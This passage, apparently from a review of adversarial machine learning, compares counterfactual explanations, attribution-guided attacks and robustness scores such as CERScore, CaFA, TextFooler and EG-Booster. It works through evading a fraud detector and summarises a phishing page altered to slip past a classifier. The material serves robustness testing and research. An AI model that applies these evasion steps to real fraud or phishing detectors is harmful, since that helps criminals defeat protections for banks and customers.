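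These correlations compare the order of the changes, not their sizes, so two methods could correlate strongly and still give different distances. Pawelczyk and colleagues also used only the L2 distance and let every method change every feature. In practice, counterfactual tools often hold some features fixed or use another distance, so their results may be less similar to an attacker's.

### Counterfactuals for the flagged payment

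The table gives the L2 distance from the flagged payment to its nearest counterfactual under different assumptions about what the fraudster can change. As before, each change brings the score to exactly zero.

| Features that may change | L2 distance | Changes to amount, account age, recent transactions and device match |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.577 | −0.444, +0.333, −0.111, +0.111 |
| Amount and account age | 0.600 | −0.480, +0.360, 0, 0 |
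| All except account age | 0.707 | −0.667, 0, −0.167, +0.167 |
| Amount only | 0.750 | −0.750, 0, 0, 0 |
| All except amount | 0.905 | 0, +0.818, −0.273, +0.273 |
| Account age only | 1.000 | 0, +1, 0, 0 |

A thief who wants to buy something at a fixed price cannot lower the amount. With the amount fixed, the distance to a wrong decision rises from 0.577 to 0.905, and most of the change must come from using an older account.

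If the fraudster leaves recent transactions and device match alone, the distance only rises from 0.577 to 0.600. A customer would also find an explanation that lists two changes easier to read than one that lists four. Unlike L2, the L1 distance favours short lists, and minimising it here changes only the amount. For tabular data, Wachter and colleagues preferred an L1 distance that divides each change by the feature's typical spread.

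### When is the new decision wrong?

Wachter and colleagues described an adversarial example as "a counterfactual by a different name". Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argues that the two differ in two ways. An adversarial example has to be misclassified, while a counterfactual need not be. A counterfactual has to be as close to the original as possible, while an adversarial example only has to be close enough.

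Freiesleben argues for the first difference with a thought experiment about a perfect image classifier. The nearest image to a handwritten 3 that gets a different label might be a similar-looking 9, which makes the 9 a counterfactual. But the classifier labels the 9 correctly, as it does every image, so it has no adversarial examples.

His loan example shows both kinds of change in one model. A bank's system rejects an applicant, and the explanation is that it would have accepted her if she had earned €5,000 more a year and had one loan fewer. If she makes those changes, the bank may well be right to lend to her. But suppose the system also accepts her if she claims to own two more pets than she does. The false claim doesn't change her ability to repay, and the bank probably won't check it.

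The robustness radius is the distance to the nearest change of decision, whether or not the new decision is wrong, so the nearest wrong decision may be further away. Sharma, Henderson and Ghosh (2019) describe *CERTIFAI*, a tool that tests models by generating counterfactuals, and give the example of a person whom a model predicts to be at risk of diabetes. The prediction changes if the person's glucose reading falls from 168 to 89. The distance between the two readings measures a weakness if someone typed in a false reading, but not if the person's glucose really is 89, because the new prediction might then be correct.

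The model's output doesn't distinguish these cases, so the tester needs another source for the true label. Testers usually assume that small changes to an image leave its label unchanged. For the card payment, the label depends on who is paying. A thief's payment is fraud whatever the amount, so every counterfactual the thief could carry out is an attack. For a medical model, a doctor may have to review the altered records.

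Closeness matters more for counterfactual explanations than for attacks. A loan counterfactual that is not the closest one may include a change that had no effect on the decision. Freiesleben imagines one that switches the applicant's gender from female to male along with other changes. Gender then looks like a cause of the rejection even if the model ignores it. An attacker doesn't mind unnecessary changes as long as they stay within the budget, and perturbations that go well past the boundary tend to work better against other models. A search can therefore show that a model fails a given budget and still give a poor estimate of the radius.

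### Getting from explanations to attacks by logic

Some explanations are logical guarantees, and these can in principle give the exact distance. *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) defines an explanation as a minimal set of feature values that forces a certain decision whatever the other features are, and a counterexample as a minimal set that forces a different decision. The paper proves that every explanation contradicts every counterexample on at least one feature. Otherwise, an input could satisfy both, and the model would have to give it two different decisions.

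Suppose a simple detector flags a payment if the device is unfamiliar and either the amount is high or the account is new. There are two explanations for a flag:

- unfamiliar device and high amount
- unfamiliar device and new account

To find the counterexamples, the tester looks for minimal sets of values that contradict both explanations. The only two are a familiar device on its own and a low amount together with an old account.

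The tester can find the nearest attack on any flagged payment by looking for the counterexample that requires the least change, leaving all other features as they were. If the payment has an unfamiliar device, a high amount and an old account, the fraudster can either imitate a familiar device or lower the amount. Both take one change, so the tester would compare their costs to the fraudster.

This gives the true minimum only if the tester has the complete set of explanations. A tester who knew only the explanation with the high amount would conclude that lowering the amount always works, but it fails when the account is new.

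Finding every counterexample is hard. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) describes exact formal explanations of neural networks as a substantial computational challenge, although verifiers can help to approximate them. Even when all the counterexamples are known, finding the smallest set of features that overlaps with each of them is NP-hard, though *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) reports that modern solvers can do it in practice. Features such as the amount must also be divided into intervals first, which limits how precisely the method can measure a distance.

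A related result for single inputs is easier to use but does not measure distance. It uses two kinds of minimal feature sets. One kind keeps the decision fixed if its features hold their current values, and the other can change the decision if its features vary. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) gives the theorem that each kind can be computed from the other. In the linear fraud detector, if there is no limit on the values, changing any one feature far enough lets the payment through. Each feature is then a minimal set that can change the decision, and all four together are the only set that keeps it fixed. These sets do not show how far away the nearest counterfactual is, which in this case is 0.577.

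### Why the distance is only an upper bound

Most counterfactual methods do not guarantee that they find the closest point. A counterfactual, like a successful attack, therefore gives only an upper bound on the robustness radius, which can be much smaller. If a search on the flagged payment returned the change in account age alone, the tester would know only that the L2 radius is at most 1, when it is actually 0.577.

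A single counterfactual gives an upper bound on the radius in every norm. The nearest L2 counterfactual changes no feature by more than 0.444, and the sizes of its changes add up to 1, so the L∞ radius is at most 0.444 and the L1 radius is at most 1. The true values are 0.333 and 0.75.

Constraints on the search can raise the measured distance but never lower it, because they remove candidates. Suppose a bank wants its detector to withstand any change of up to 0.8 in L2 distance. If the test holds the amount fixed, the closest counterfactual is at 0.905, so the detector passes, even though a fraudster who can lower the amount could evade it with a change of only 0.577.

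Freezing a feature is right if the attacker cannot change it under the threat model. But many counterfactual tools also require the altered record to look like a typical customer's, because advice to a real person would otherwise be useless, whereas an attacker's record does not have to look typical.

In CERTIFAI's diabetes example, an unconstrained search changed one person's prediction by lowering their body mass index from 35.3 to 10.1. Sharma and colleagues rightly treat this explanation as infeasible. With limits on the features, the search lowered glucose from 115 to 71 instead. The limits make the explanation more useful to a patient, but whether they help a tester depends on the system. If applicants enter their own numbers and nobody checks them, an applicant could change the prediction by entering a body mass index of 10.1.

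Requiring the search to return plausible records may steer it away from the model's worst errors. Freiesleben attributes the abundance of adversarial images partly to the size of the input space. Training images cover a tiny part of that space, and a model is less reliable on inputs unlike its training data. A search that stays close to the training data mostly avoids those inputs.

A tester can deal with this by running the search twice. The first run measures robustness and should include only the limits that the attacker faces. The second adds plausibility constraints to find weaknesses that ordinary-looking records can also trigger. Fraud staff would probably find such records harder to notice.

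### CERScore

Sharma and colleagues turned counterfactual distance into a score for a whole model. CERTIFAI finds counterfactuals with a genetic algorithm. It starts with random inputs that already get a different decision from the original. It then keeps the ones closest to the original, changes some of their values at random, swaps values between them and discards any that no longer get a different decision. After many rounds, the closest surviving input is the counterfactual c*. The CERScore is the average distance over all tested inputs:

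CERScore = E[d(x, c*)]

A higher score is meant to indicate a more robust model. A normalised version divides the score by the average distance between two data points of the same class, so testers can compare models trained on different data.

The method needs only the model's decisions, so it works on decision trees and on models with masked gradients. It would work on the rounded fraud detector, for example, because it starts from payments that the detector already lets through. But each distance is an upper bound, so the score can be high because the model is robust or because the search missed a closer counterfactual. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) adds that a search which only rewards closeness does not account for how many features it changes.

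The search can require a very large number of model queries for images. On handwritten digits, Sharma and colleagues used 30,000 candidates and 1,000 rounds, or about 30 million queries for a single image, far more than recent black-box attacks need. The search did find altered digits that look nearly identical to the originals, against a network with a test accuracy of 99.46%.

They then scored three photograph classifiers on 5,000 images, using 1/SSIM as the distance. SSIM measures visual similarity and equals 1 for identical images, so the lowest possible score is 1, not 0. They compared the results with CLEVER, an earlier robustness score that uses the model's gradients.

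| Network | CERScore | 95% confidence interval | CLEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 1.17 | 1.09–1.25 | 0.229 |
| MobileNet | 1.08 | 1.06–1.09 | 0.151 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.06 | 1.05–1.08 | 0.137 |

Both scores rank the networks in the same order. This is encouraging for a method with no access to the gradients, but the evidence is weak because two unrelated scores would agree on the order of three networks one time in six, and the intervals for MobileNet and ResNet-50 overlap. The intervals also cover only the variation between images, not the error from searches that stopped too far away.

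On three small tabular datasets, a neural network got the highest normalised robustness score each time and a decision tree the lowest. On the diabetes data, the network scored 0.486 and the tree 0.074. The network beat a support vector machine by only 0.003 on the breast cancer data and 0.006 on the iris data. Sharma and colleagues suggest that developers can use the score to choose the most robust model, but differences this small could easily come from the search for counterfactuals.

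### Counting the attacker's costs

*CaFA* measures robustness by how often an attack succeeds within a limit on changes to the input, instead of by average distance. It measures these changes in two ways. The first is the largest change to any ordered feature as a share of that feature's range, which could not exceed 1/30 in most of the experiments. The second is the number of features the attacker changes, which the system tries to minimise.

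The system runs a version of PGD adapted to tabular data, then scores each feature by multiplying the gradient by the change and dividing by the feature's range. It freezes the feature with the lowest score and runs the attack again, repeating this until the attack can no longer improve. If the fraud detector's features all had the same range and the L∞ budget were 0.5, the system would freeze recent transactions and device match. The attack would still succeed by changing account age and amount by 0.429 each. If account age were frozen as well, the attack would fail, because the amount alone would have to fall by 0.75.

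The system also learns rules from the training data about which values can occur together, and a logic solver adjusts the altered record to satisfy them. Ordinary PGD, with a far larger budget and no knowledge of the rules, changed every decision of a neural network that detects phishing pages, but only 0.3% of the altered records satisfied the rules. With the full system, 58.5% of records both changed the decision and satisfied the rules. On a dataset about bank customers, the corresponding figures were 4.9% for PGD and 27.3% for the full system.

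The learned rules are imperfect, and a tester has to decide how strict to make them. Across the three datasets, between 5% and 15% of genuine test records broke at least one rule. An attack that produced such a record would count as infeasible even though real customers have records like it. On the bank data, a loose set of rules accepted 99% of genuine records but caught only 7% of records the researchers had deliberately corrupted. Under these rules, the attack succeeded about 78% of the time. A stricter set accepted 88% of genuine records and caught 75% of the corrupted ones, and the attack's success rate fell to about 30%. Both tests used the same network, so the rules accounted for much of its apparent robustness.

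To see which attacks were possible in practice, the researchers tried to rebuild 11 real phishing pages according to the attack's instructions. They succeeded for up to about 55% of the pages. Adding the learned rules worked no better than changing as few features as possible, because the rules missed subtle relationships, such as those between different kinds of links on a page.

One successful attack needed only a web address one character longer with one digit fewer, and a function that sends form data by email. The researchers put that function in a part of the page's code that never runs. The page looked and worked exactly as before, but the detector no longer recognised it.

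### The tolerance-region confusion matrix

An average distance doesn't show which mistakes are easy to cause. *Optimized Instance Alteration for Explaining and Assessing Robustness of Classifiers* (Kuriabov, Miller and Li, 2026) proposes a tolerance-region confusion matrix that does. An ordinary confusion matrix counts how often a model labels a 3 as an 8, while this one gives the share of 3s that a search can alter, within a budget τ, so that the model labels them as 8s.

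The budget limits a penalty that combines the squared L2 distance with a term for each pair of changed pixels. This term is small for neighbouring pixels and large for distant ones, so the search favours compact edits that a person can interpret. The matrix is summarised by a vulnerability score, which is the total number of wrong classes within reach across all images, divided by the number of images and by the number of classes. With ten digits, the score cannot exceed 0.9, because only nine classes are wrong for each image. Multiplying the score by ten gives the average number of wrong digits within reach of an image.

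They tested four models on 100 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, ten for each digit.

| Budget τ | Neural network | Logistic regression | Decision tree | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0.280 | 0.106 | 0.045 | 0.006 |
| 350 | 0.737 | 0.206 | 0.073 | 0.016 |
| 700 | 0.900 | 0.278 | 0.098 | 0.027 |

The neural network was the most accurate of the four models on unaltered images, but at the smallest budget the search could make it misclassify each image as an average of 2.8 wrong digits. At the largest budget, the search could make it misclassify every image as any other digit. For the random forest, which combines many decision trees, the average was 0.27 wrong digits even at the largest budget. Kuriabov and colleagues conclude that the forest is the most robust model and the neural network clearly the least.

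The search did not work equally well for all the models, however. It follows gradients, which the forest does not have, so the researchers trained a neural network to imitate the forest's probabilities, searched for altered images on this stand-in and checked each result on the real forest. Every success is genuine because the forest itself had to change its decision. But a failure may only mean that the stand-in's boundary was in a different place, so the forest's low figures may make it look harder to manipulate than it is. The decision tree and the logistic regression also had stand-ins, while the search on the neural network used that network's own gradients.

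Sharma and colleagues queried their decision trees directly and got the opposite ranking, with the tree the least robust and the neural network the most robust. They used different data and a different distance measure, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other. Still, a tester who wants to compare a forest with a neural network should run the same query-only search on both.

The scoring may also count against the neural network. The researchers repeated each search with different weights on the penalty. If the search reached a class at every weight, they counted that class as reachable at all three budgets, even if the altered images exceeded the smallest budget. This is most likely with a model that is easy to search. At a budget large enough to turn any digit into any other, some altered images may also look like the new digit, and the model would then be right to relabel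 them.

The penalty also excludes attacks that make faint changes across the whole image, as PGD with an L∞ budget does. Shifting all 784 pixels of a digit by 8/255 gives a value of more than 7,000 under the penalty's formula, ten times the largest budget, because nearly all pairs of changed pixels are far apart. The matrix could therefore show almost no reachable errors for a model that PGD defeats easily.

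## Do explanations help a tester find successful attacks faster?

Explanations can help a tester find successful attacks much faster if the tester would otherwise choose features at random. The evidence that explanation-guided attacks beat strong direct attacks is much weaker, because researchers have mostly compared them with weak attacks or allowed them extra queries. The gain also depends on whether the tester has the model's gradients or can only send queries.

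### How the search works

An explanation-guided attack uses an attribution to decide which features to change. The tester

1. ranks the input's features by attribution,
2. removes the features that the attacker cannot change under the threat model,
3. changes the highest-ranked remaining feature within the budget,
4. queries the model again, and
5. stops if the decision is wrong, or moves on to the next feature until the budget runs out.

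Some versions recompute the attribution after every change, which costs more but keeps the ranking up to date.

Suppose the fraudster can change each of the flagged payment's four features by up to 0.5. The table shows the detector's score after each change if the tester moves each feature in the direction that lowers the score.

| Order of changes | 1 change | 2 changes | 3 changes | 4 changes |
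|---|---|---|---|---|
| By size of attribution | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.75 |
| By size of gradient | 0.5 | −0.25 | | |

The score drops below zero only after both the amount and the account age have changed. Account age has an attribution of zero, so a tester following the attributions changes it last and needs all four changes. A tester following the gradients needs two, and one choosing a random order would need 3.3 on average. The zero attribution also doesn't show whether to raise or lower account age, so the tester may have to try both.

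This payment is an unlucky case because its account is exactly as old as the baseline's. But an explanation can do worse than chance, so a study of explanation-guided attacks needs a random order as a control.

### Saliency maps

Papernot and colleagues described an early attack of this kind in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015). It starts from the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every class score Fⱼ with respect to every feature xᵢ. To push an image towards a target class t by brightening pixels, the attack gives each pixel the value

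Sᵢ = (∂F_t/∂xᵢ) · |Σ over j ≠ t of ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ|

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack builds a map that gives each pixel a value for how much brightening it would raise the target class's score and lower the combined score of the other classes. The value is zero if brightening the pixel would lower the target's score or raise the others' combined score. The attack changes the pixels with the highest values, recomputes the map and repeats. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey, reports that the attack succeeded 97% of the time while changing only 4.02% of the input features, but ran very slowly.

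This saliency map consists of derivatives, so it measures sensitivity and avoids the problem with account age. Its use of derivatives also makes an attack based on it hard to distinguish from a direct one. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022) breaks gradient attacks down into interchangeable parts and treats the saliency map as an optional part. DeepFool's step can be written as a saliency map. A tester who runs DeepFool or PGD is therefore already using the information in such a map. It is still an open question whether a method that measures contribution, such as SHAP, adds anything.

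### Ranking words

A tester who can only query a text classifier can't compute its Jacobian, and can't change a word by a small amount. TextFooler, the attack in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), gets around both problems by deleting each word in turn and recording how far the correct class's score falls, which is a form of occlusion. If deleting a word changes the predicted class, the attack adds the rise in the new class's score to that fall.

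TextFooler then works down the ranking, skipping words like "the" and "when". It replaces each remaining word with a near-synonym that is the same part of speech and, according to an automatic measure, preserves the sentence's meaning. It stops as soon as the classifier's prediction changes.

To test whether the ranking mattered, Jin and colleagues chose words at random instead and kept everything else the same, including the share of words changed. The table shows the accuracy of BERT, a language model they had trained for each task.

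| Task | Words changed | No attack | Random words | Ranked words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews: positive or negative | 16.7% | 86.0% | 68.3% | 11.5% |
| News: topic | 22.0% | 94.2% | 80.8% | 12.5% |
| Sentence pairs: does one follow from the other? | 18.5% | 89.4% | 59.2% | 4.0% |

Changing the ranked words lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 75 to 85 percentage points, compared with 13 to 30 for random changes. The ranking takes only about one in eight of the attack's queries, since these film reviews average 20 words and the full attack takes 166 queries.

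Deletion probably works so well here because the attacker replaces whole words, and the tester's deletion of a word changes the text about as much as replacing it would.

Jin and colleagues also compared TextFooler with earlier attacks. On long film reviews, TextFooler fooled a recurrent network 99.7% of the time by changing 5.1% of the words. An earlier attack that searched through every word succeeded 97.0% of the time and changed 14.7% of the words. They did not report how many queries the earlier attack used, so the comparison does not show which was faster.

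Some of the successful attacks may not have caused model errors, because the alterations may have changed the correct label. When people labelled 100 altered sentence pairs, their labels matched those of the originals only 85% of the time. For film reviews, they matched 92% of the time.

### From diagnosis to EG-Booster

*Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks* (Amich and Eshete, 2021) tested explanation-guided search on eight research classifiers. Seven label computer programs as malicious or harmless, and one reads handwritten digits. The unguided attack on the program classifiers altered features step by step until the label changed, and the unguided attack on the digit classifier added random noise to the background. The guided versions altered only features that LIME or SHAP scored as supporting the correct label. The attacks on the program classifiers changed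 lists of features without rebuilding the programs, so the tests did not establish that the altered programs would still run.

Guidance from explanations lowered accuracy under attack by a further 13.4 percentage points on average, but the effect varied widely. Accuracy fell from 56.1% to 27.2% for one ensemble of trees, but only from 12.1% to 11.7% for a deep network that used the same kind of data. The unguided attack is a reasonable stand-in for random choice, but Amich and Eshete did not count queries or run a strong direct attack.

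They also used the explanations to diagnose the attacks. After each unguided attack, they computed a new explanation and found that, on average, 36% of the altered features still supported the correct label. With guidance, the share was about 20 percentage points lower. Part of this improvement is due to the design, since the same tools were used to choose the features and to evaluate the result. The evaluations also may not be reliable. The guided attack reduced a random forest's accuracy to zero, yet LIME scored 51% of the alterations as supporting the correct label.

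*EG-Booster* (Amich and Eshete, 2021) modifies the output of an existing attack on an image classifier. It first uses SHAP to find the pixels that count against the correct class and undoes the attack's changes to them. If the attack had succeeded, the tool keeps only the reversals that leave the image misclassified. If the image is still classified correctly, the tool adds random changes to pixels that support the correct class until the decision changes or the budget runs out. SHAP therefore determines where to make the new changes, but not their size or direction.

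The table gives some of the results for a nominal budget of 0.3. HopSkipJump is an attack that sees only the model's decisions.

| Network | Attack | Success alone | Success with EG-Booster | Number of altered features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Fast gradient sign, L∞ | 28.2% | 89.7% | +14.4% |
| Digits | PGD, L∞ | 55.1% | 88.7% | −4.4% |
| Digits | PGD, L2 | 99.8% | 99.9% | −5.5% |
| Photographs | HopSkipJump, L∞ | 14.0% | 28.9% | −36.2% |
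| Photographs | PGD, L∞ | 91.1% | 92.3% | −51.2% |
| Photographs | Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 99.2% | 99.2% | −52.2% |
| Photographs, adversarially trained | PGD, L2 | 9.7% | 18.4% | −41.2% |
| Photographs, adversarially trained | Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 99.0% | 99.8% | −51.2% |

EG-Booster most improved attacks that had performed poorly. When an attack already succeeded on nearly every image, it could hardly raise the success rate, but on photographs it removed about half of the altered features.

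Some of the attacks appear to have performed poorly because of how the researchers set them up. No single pixel can change by more than the L2 size of the whole perturbation, so any perturbation within an L2 budget of 0.3 is also within an L∞ budget of 0.3. An L∞ attack should therefore succeed at least as often as an L2 attack with the same budget. But on the digits, PGD succeeded on 99.8% of images under L2 and only 55.1% under L∞. Either the L2 attack exceeded its budget or the L∞ attack missed many successful perturbations within its own. If the L∞ attack missed them, better tuning would have improved PGD more than EG-Booster did, without using explanations.

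EG-Booster also used more computing time than the original attacks. It took an average of 0.55 seconds per digit, 27 seconds per photograph on the undefended network and 82 seconds per photograph on the adversarially trained one. At 82 seconds each, 5,000 images take almost five days. A tester could instead use that time to run PGD from many more starting points. Amich and Eshete did not try this, and they did not test undoing and adding changes at randomly chosen pixels, so it is unclear from their results how much of the gain came from SHAP.

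EG-Booster produced almost identical classifications over ten runs, although SHAP's ranking of the top features varied more. Amich and Eshete attribute this consistency to EG-Booster's use of only the sign of each SHAP value, which changes less between runs than the value's size.

### SHAP against the fast gradient sign method

*Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Computer Vision using SHAP Values* (Mollard, Becker and Röhrbein, 2026) presents an attack that uses SHAP values instead of gradients. It selects very bright or very dark pixels with large SHAP values and shifts each in proportion to the size of its SHAP value. It therefore changes fewer pixels than the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel by the same amount.

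The SHAP attack caused more errors than the fast gradient sign method on three of four datasets: 73% against 52% on animal faces, 60% against 34% on digits, and 98% against 69% on human faces. On the fourth, a second set of cat and dog pictures, the fast gradient sign method caused more errors, 98% against 89%.

These figures are hard to interpret because the two attacks had no common budget. Mollard and colleagues adjusted the strength of each attack until the changes looked similarly faint. The fast gradient sign method had a budget of 0.2 (about 51 of the 255 steps of each colour value) on three datasets, but only 0.01 on the cats and dogs dataset, where it outperformed the other attack. They reported no random control, no comparison with PGD or Carlini-Wagner, and no matched number of queries.

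The written explanation also doesn't match the attack's formula. According to the explanation, pixels that count against the correct class should move to the extremes of the brightness range to strengthen their effect. But the formula darkens bright pixels and brightens dark ones whatever the sign of the SHAP value, so it moves these pixels the other way.

Mollard and colleagues attribute the gradient attack's weaker results to gradient masking. This is plausible because SHAP can still rank features when gradients are flat, as they are on the fraud detector that rounds its inputs. But they did not compare the SHAP attack with other remedies for masking, such as computing the gradient from the raw scores or using an attack that needs only queries.

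### Testing every pair of features

*Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids* (Sánchez Collado, 2026) reports a more complete control on a small research system that detects intrusions in a laboratory model of a power grid. The system had only six features, which form 15 pairs. The study changed every pair by the same amount and measured the accuracy of two classifiers, a random forest and a support vector machine. The most damaging pair was the one SHAP had ranked highest for the forest.

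A random guess would have found this pair one time in 15, so the result is encouraging but could be luck. With so few features, a tester could skip SHAP and try all 15 pairs, as the thesis did. A ranking becomes more useful as the number of features grows. One dataset that Amich and Eshete used has 1,549 features, which form almost 1.2 million pairs.

Changing the top two features did not always help the attacker. For one type of intrusion, the forest's detection rate rose from 88.9% to 100%, while the support vector machine's fell to zero. A high SHAP value indicates that a feature matters to the forest, but the tester still has to query the model to see whether a particular change works. Sánchez Collado also changed only the recorded features and did not turn those changes into working network traffic.

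The thesis also covers power-quality recognition, which classifies disturbances in an electrical signal. This experiment altered the training data, so it does not measure robustness at the time of use, but it included a random control. Adding noise to the quarter of the features that SHAP ranked highest reduced accuracy to 79.7%, while adding it to a random quarter reduced accuracy to 69.5%. With LIME's ranking, accuracy fell to 38.9%. The results varied considerably between runs, but they give no reason to assume that an explanation will always work better than random selection.

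### What would be a fair comparison?

A tester who wants to know whether explanations speed up the search on a particular model can run several attacks on the same inputs, with the same threat model and budget and the same limit on queries:

- changing features in random order
- changing them in order of attribution
- a direct attack suited to the tester's access
- the same direct attack, followed by undoing changes in random order

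Queries used to compute the explanation have to count towards the query limit. The comparison with undoing changes at random is necessary because a tool like EG-Booster combines an explanation with extra trial and error, which might account for most of the benefit. For each attack, the tester should record how many inputs fooled the model at several query counts, since an attack that leads after 100 queries may be behind after 1,000.

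If the tester has gradients, the direct attack should be at least as strong as AutoAttack. A guided attack that fools fewer inputs overall can still be worth running if it fools some that AutoAttack missed, because each success lowers the upper limit on that input's robustness radius. The studies above report only total success rates, which do not show how often guided attacks find such inputs.

A tester who can only send queries has to weigh using them for an explanation against using them for the attack itself. For the fraud detector, occlusion takes five queries, one for the original payment and one for each feature, and exact SHAP values take 16. Five queries are also enough to move each feature by 0.5 and see how the score responds. This direct measurement finds the effect of account age, which occlusion misses.

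When a tester has only a small number of queries, measuring sensitivity directly usually works better for numerical features. Text is different because deleting a word is already close to the change an attacker would make. This may be why TextFooler shows the clearest advantage over random choice.

For images, measuring every pixel separately takes thousands of queries. The tester can use fewer queries by changing whole patches, but then the ranking doesn't show differences within a patch.

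### Shorter attacks that are easier to explain

Even if explanations do not raise the success rate, they can help the tester turn a successful attack into one that changes fewer features. Suppose a direct attack on the flagged payment uses an L∞ budget of 0.4, changes all four features and brings the score to −0.3. Device match has a negative attribution, so EG-Booster's rule would restore its original value. The score would rise to −0.1, and the payment would still get through with three changes instead of four.

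The explanation was not essential here. Restoring recent transactions would have worked equally well, and a tester who tried the features one by one would have found this too. *CaFA* also reduces the number of changes, but it uses gradients instead of SHAP. An explanation only suggests which features to try first, and this matters more for an image with thousands of altered pixels.

An attack that changes only a few features is easier to act on than one that changes all of them. If it changes only the amount and two other fields, the fraud team can ask whether a criminal controls those fields and whether the detector relies on them too heavily. But removing changes does not necessarily reduce the size of the attack in every norm. In this example, the largest change to any feature is still 0.4, so the L∞ size is unchanged.

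An attribution can also explain why the attack worked if the tester uses the original payment as the baseline. The altered payment's attributions then add up to the exact change in the score. For the four-feature attack, they are −0.8 for the amount, −0.6 for account age and −0.2 for each of the other two features, a total of −1.8.

The tester can check this explanation by undoing the changes. Restoring either the original amount or the original account age alone makes the detector flag the payment again. If the tester restores only recent transactions or only device match, the payment still gets through, but restoring both brings the score to 0.1 and the detector catches it. The attack therefore needs the changes to amount and account age, plus at least one of the other two.

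## Can a model's explanations predict its robustness without an attack?

A developer with many candidate models may not want to attack all of them, because an attack can take thousands of gradient computations per input, while a plain gradient explanation takes one. Researchers have looked for properties of explanations that correlate with robustness, such as how evenly the attribution spreads over the features or how closely it resembles the object in an image. Some of these properties separate robust models from fragile ones of the same kind, but they are much less reliable when the candidates are similarly robust or when the attacker's budget changes.

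### Evenly spread attributions

If a model's decisions rest on a few features, an attacker who can change only a few features will probably find it easy to fool. Melis, Scalas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?*, tested whether evenly spread attributions are a sign of robustness. They used two measures of evenness. One sorts the m attributions by absolute size and uses F(k), the share of the total that belongs to the k largest:

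E₁ = 2/(m − 1) · [m − (F(1) + … + F(m))]

The other divides the total by the largest attribution and by m:

E₂ = (|r₁| + … + |r_m|) / (m · max |rᵢ|)

E₁ and E₂ both equal 1 when all features have the same absolute attribution. For the flagged payment's attributions, (2, 0, 0.2, −0.2), E₁ is 0.17 and E₂ is 0.3, because the amount's attribution is much larger than the others. For the fraud detector's gradient, E₁ is 0.59 and E₂ is 0.56.

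Whether evenness helps depends on the attacker. The two linear detectors below both have a margin of 1 and the same gradient L2 norm.

| Weights | E₁ | L1 radius | L2 radius | L∞ radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

Spreading the weights doubles the L1 radius and halves the L∞ radius. A tester who preferred explanations that spread importance evenly across features would therefore choose the right detector against an attacker with an L1 budget, but not against one who can shift every feature slightly.

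The evenness of the attributions also doesn't reflect the margin. Raising the fraud detector's constant term from −0.5 to 0.5 increases the payment's L∞ radius from 0.333 to 0.556 without changing the attributions.

Melis and colleagues studied an attacker who makes few changes. They trained five malware detectors on each of two collections of more than 120,000 Android apps. The detectors see an app as a long list of yes-or-no features, such as whether it asks for permission to send text messages. The attack could add features but not remove any, since removal might break the malware. For each detector, the researchers measured the correlation across apps between the evenness of the explanation and how well the detector withstood the attack. These are the correlations for E₁ with integrated gradients:

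| Detector | Apps from 2010–2012 | Apps from 2014–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Support vector machine, linear with capped weights | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Logistic regression | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Support vector machine, linear | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Ridge regression | 0.47 | 0.18 |

Plain gradients did much worse. A linear detector has the same gradient for every app, so no correlation can be computed. For the nonlinear detector, the correlation was 0.04 on the older apps and −0.78 on the newer ones. This doesn't contradict the formula for the robustness radius, because the formula uses the gradient's size and the margin, and evenness leaves out both.

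The good results for integrated gradients are a little odd, because this attacker can only add features that are absent from the app, and with an all-zero baseline those features get an attribution of zero. Any link with robustness must therefore be indirect, perhaps through the size of the app's original score. For a linear detector, the tester doesn't need an indirect measure. The attacker's best move is to add the absent features with the most negative weights, so sorting those weights gives the exact number of additions needed to evade detection. The correlation was strongest for the nonlinear detector, which has no such shortcut.

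A correlation across apps also does not establish that evenness can rank detectors. The detector with capped weights was the most robust of the five, and fooling it took more than 20 added features on average, but its designers had capped the weights in order to spread them more evenly. Even for this detector, a higher E₁ did not always mean greater robustness. One malicious app with an E₁ of 73% needed 31 additions, while another with an E₁ of 63% needed 39.

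### A score for black-box models

*Scoring Black-Box Models for Adversarial Robustness* (Vora and Samala, 2022) proposes the brittle-score, which needs only queries to the model. The score is the average absolute LIME weight over all features and a sample of inputs. The paper treats the LIME weights as a stand-in for the gradient, so a lower score should mean a more robust model.

They tested it on models from RobustBench, which also supplied each model's accuracy under attack. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs.

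| Accuracy under attack | Brittle-score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.6028 |
| 41.44% | 0.5984 |
| 49.25% | 0.5962 |
| 56.17% | 0.5960 |
| 60.27% | 0.5960 |
| 66.56% | 0.5956 |

Apart from the tie, the order is correct, and it was also correct for five models on a second dataset and four on a third. Chance would rarely produce that. But the differences in score are tiny. Three of the models above differ by up to 11 percentage points in accuracy under attack, while their scores differ by 0.0002. On the third dataset, ImageNet, the most robust model's score was only 0.04% below the undefended model's, and that comparison used 100 images. Vora and Samala gave no error bars, so it is unclear whether another sample of images would produce the same order.

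The score also depends on the scale of the model's output. If LIME recovers the fraud detector's weights, dividing the detector's weights and constant term by 10 lowers the brittle-score from 1.125 to 0.1125, although the detector is as robust as before.

The method also doesn't always save queries. Vora and Samala used 1,000 samples per image to fit LIME. Some black-box attacks that use the model's output scores, as LIME does, need fewer queries, although attacks that use only its decisions usually need more. Vora and Samala's score needs no labels, which they count as an advantage, but a search for the smallest change to an image that alters the model's decision doesn't need them either.

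### Gradients that resemble the input

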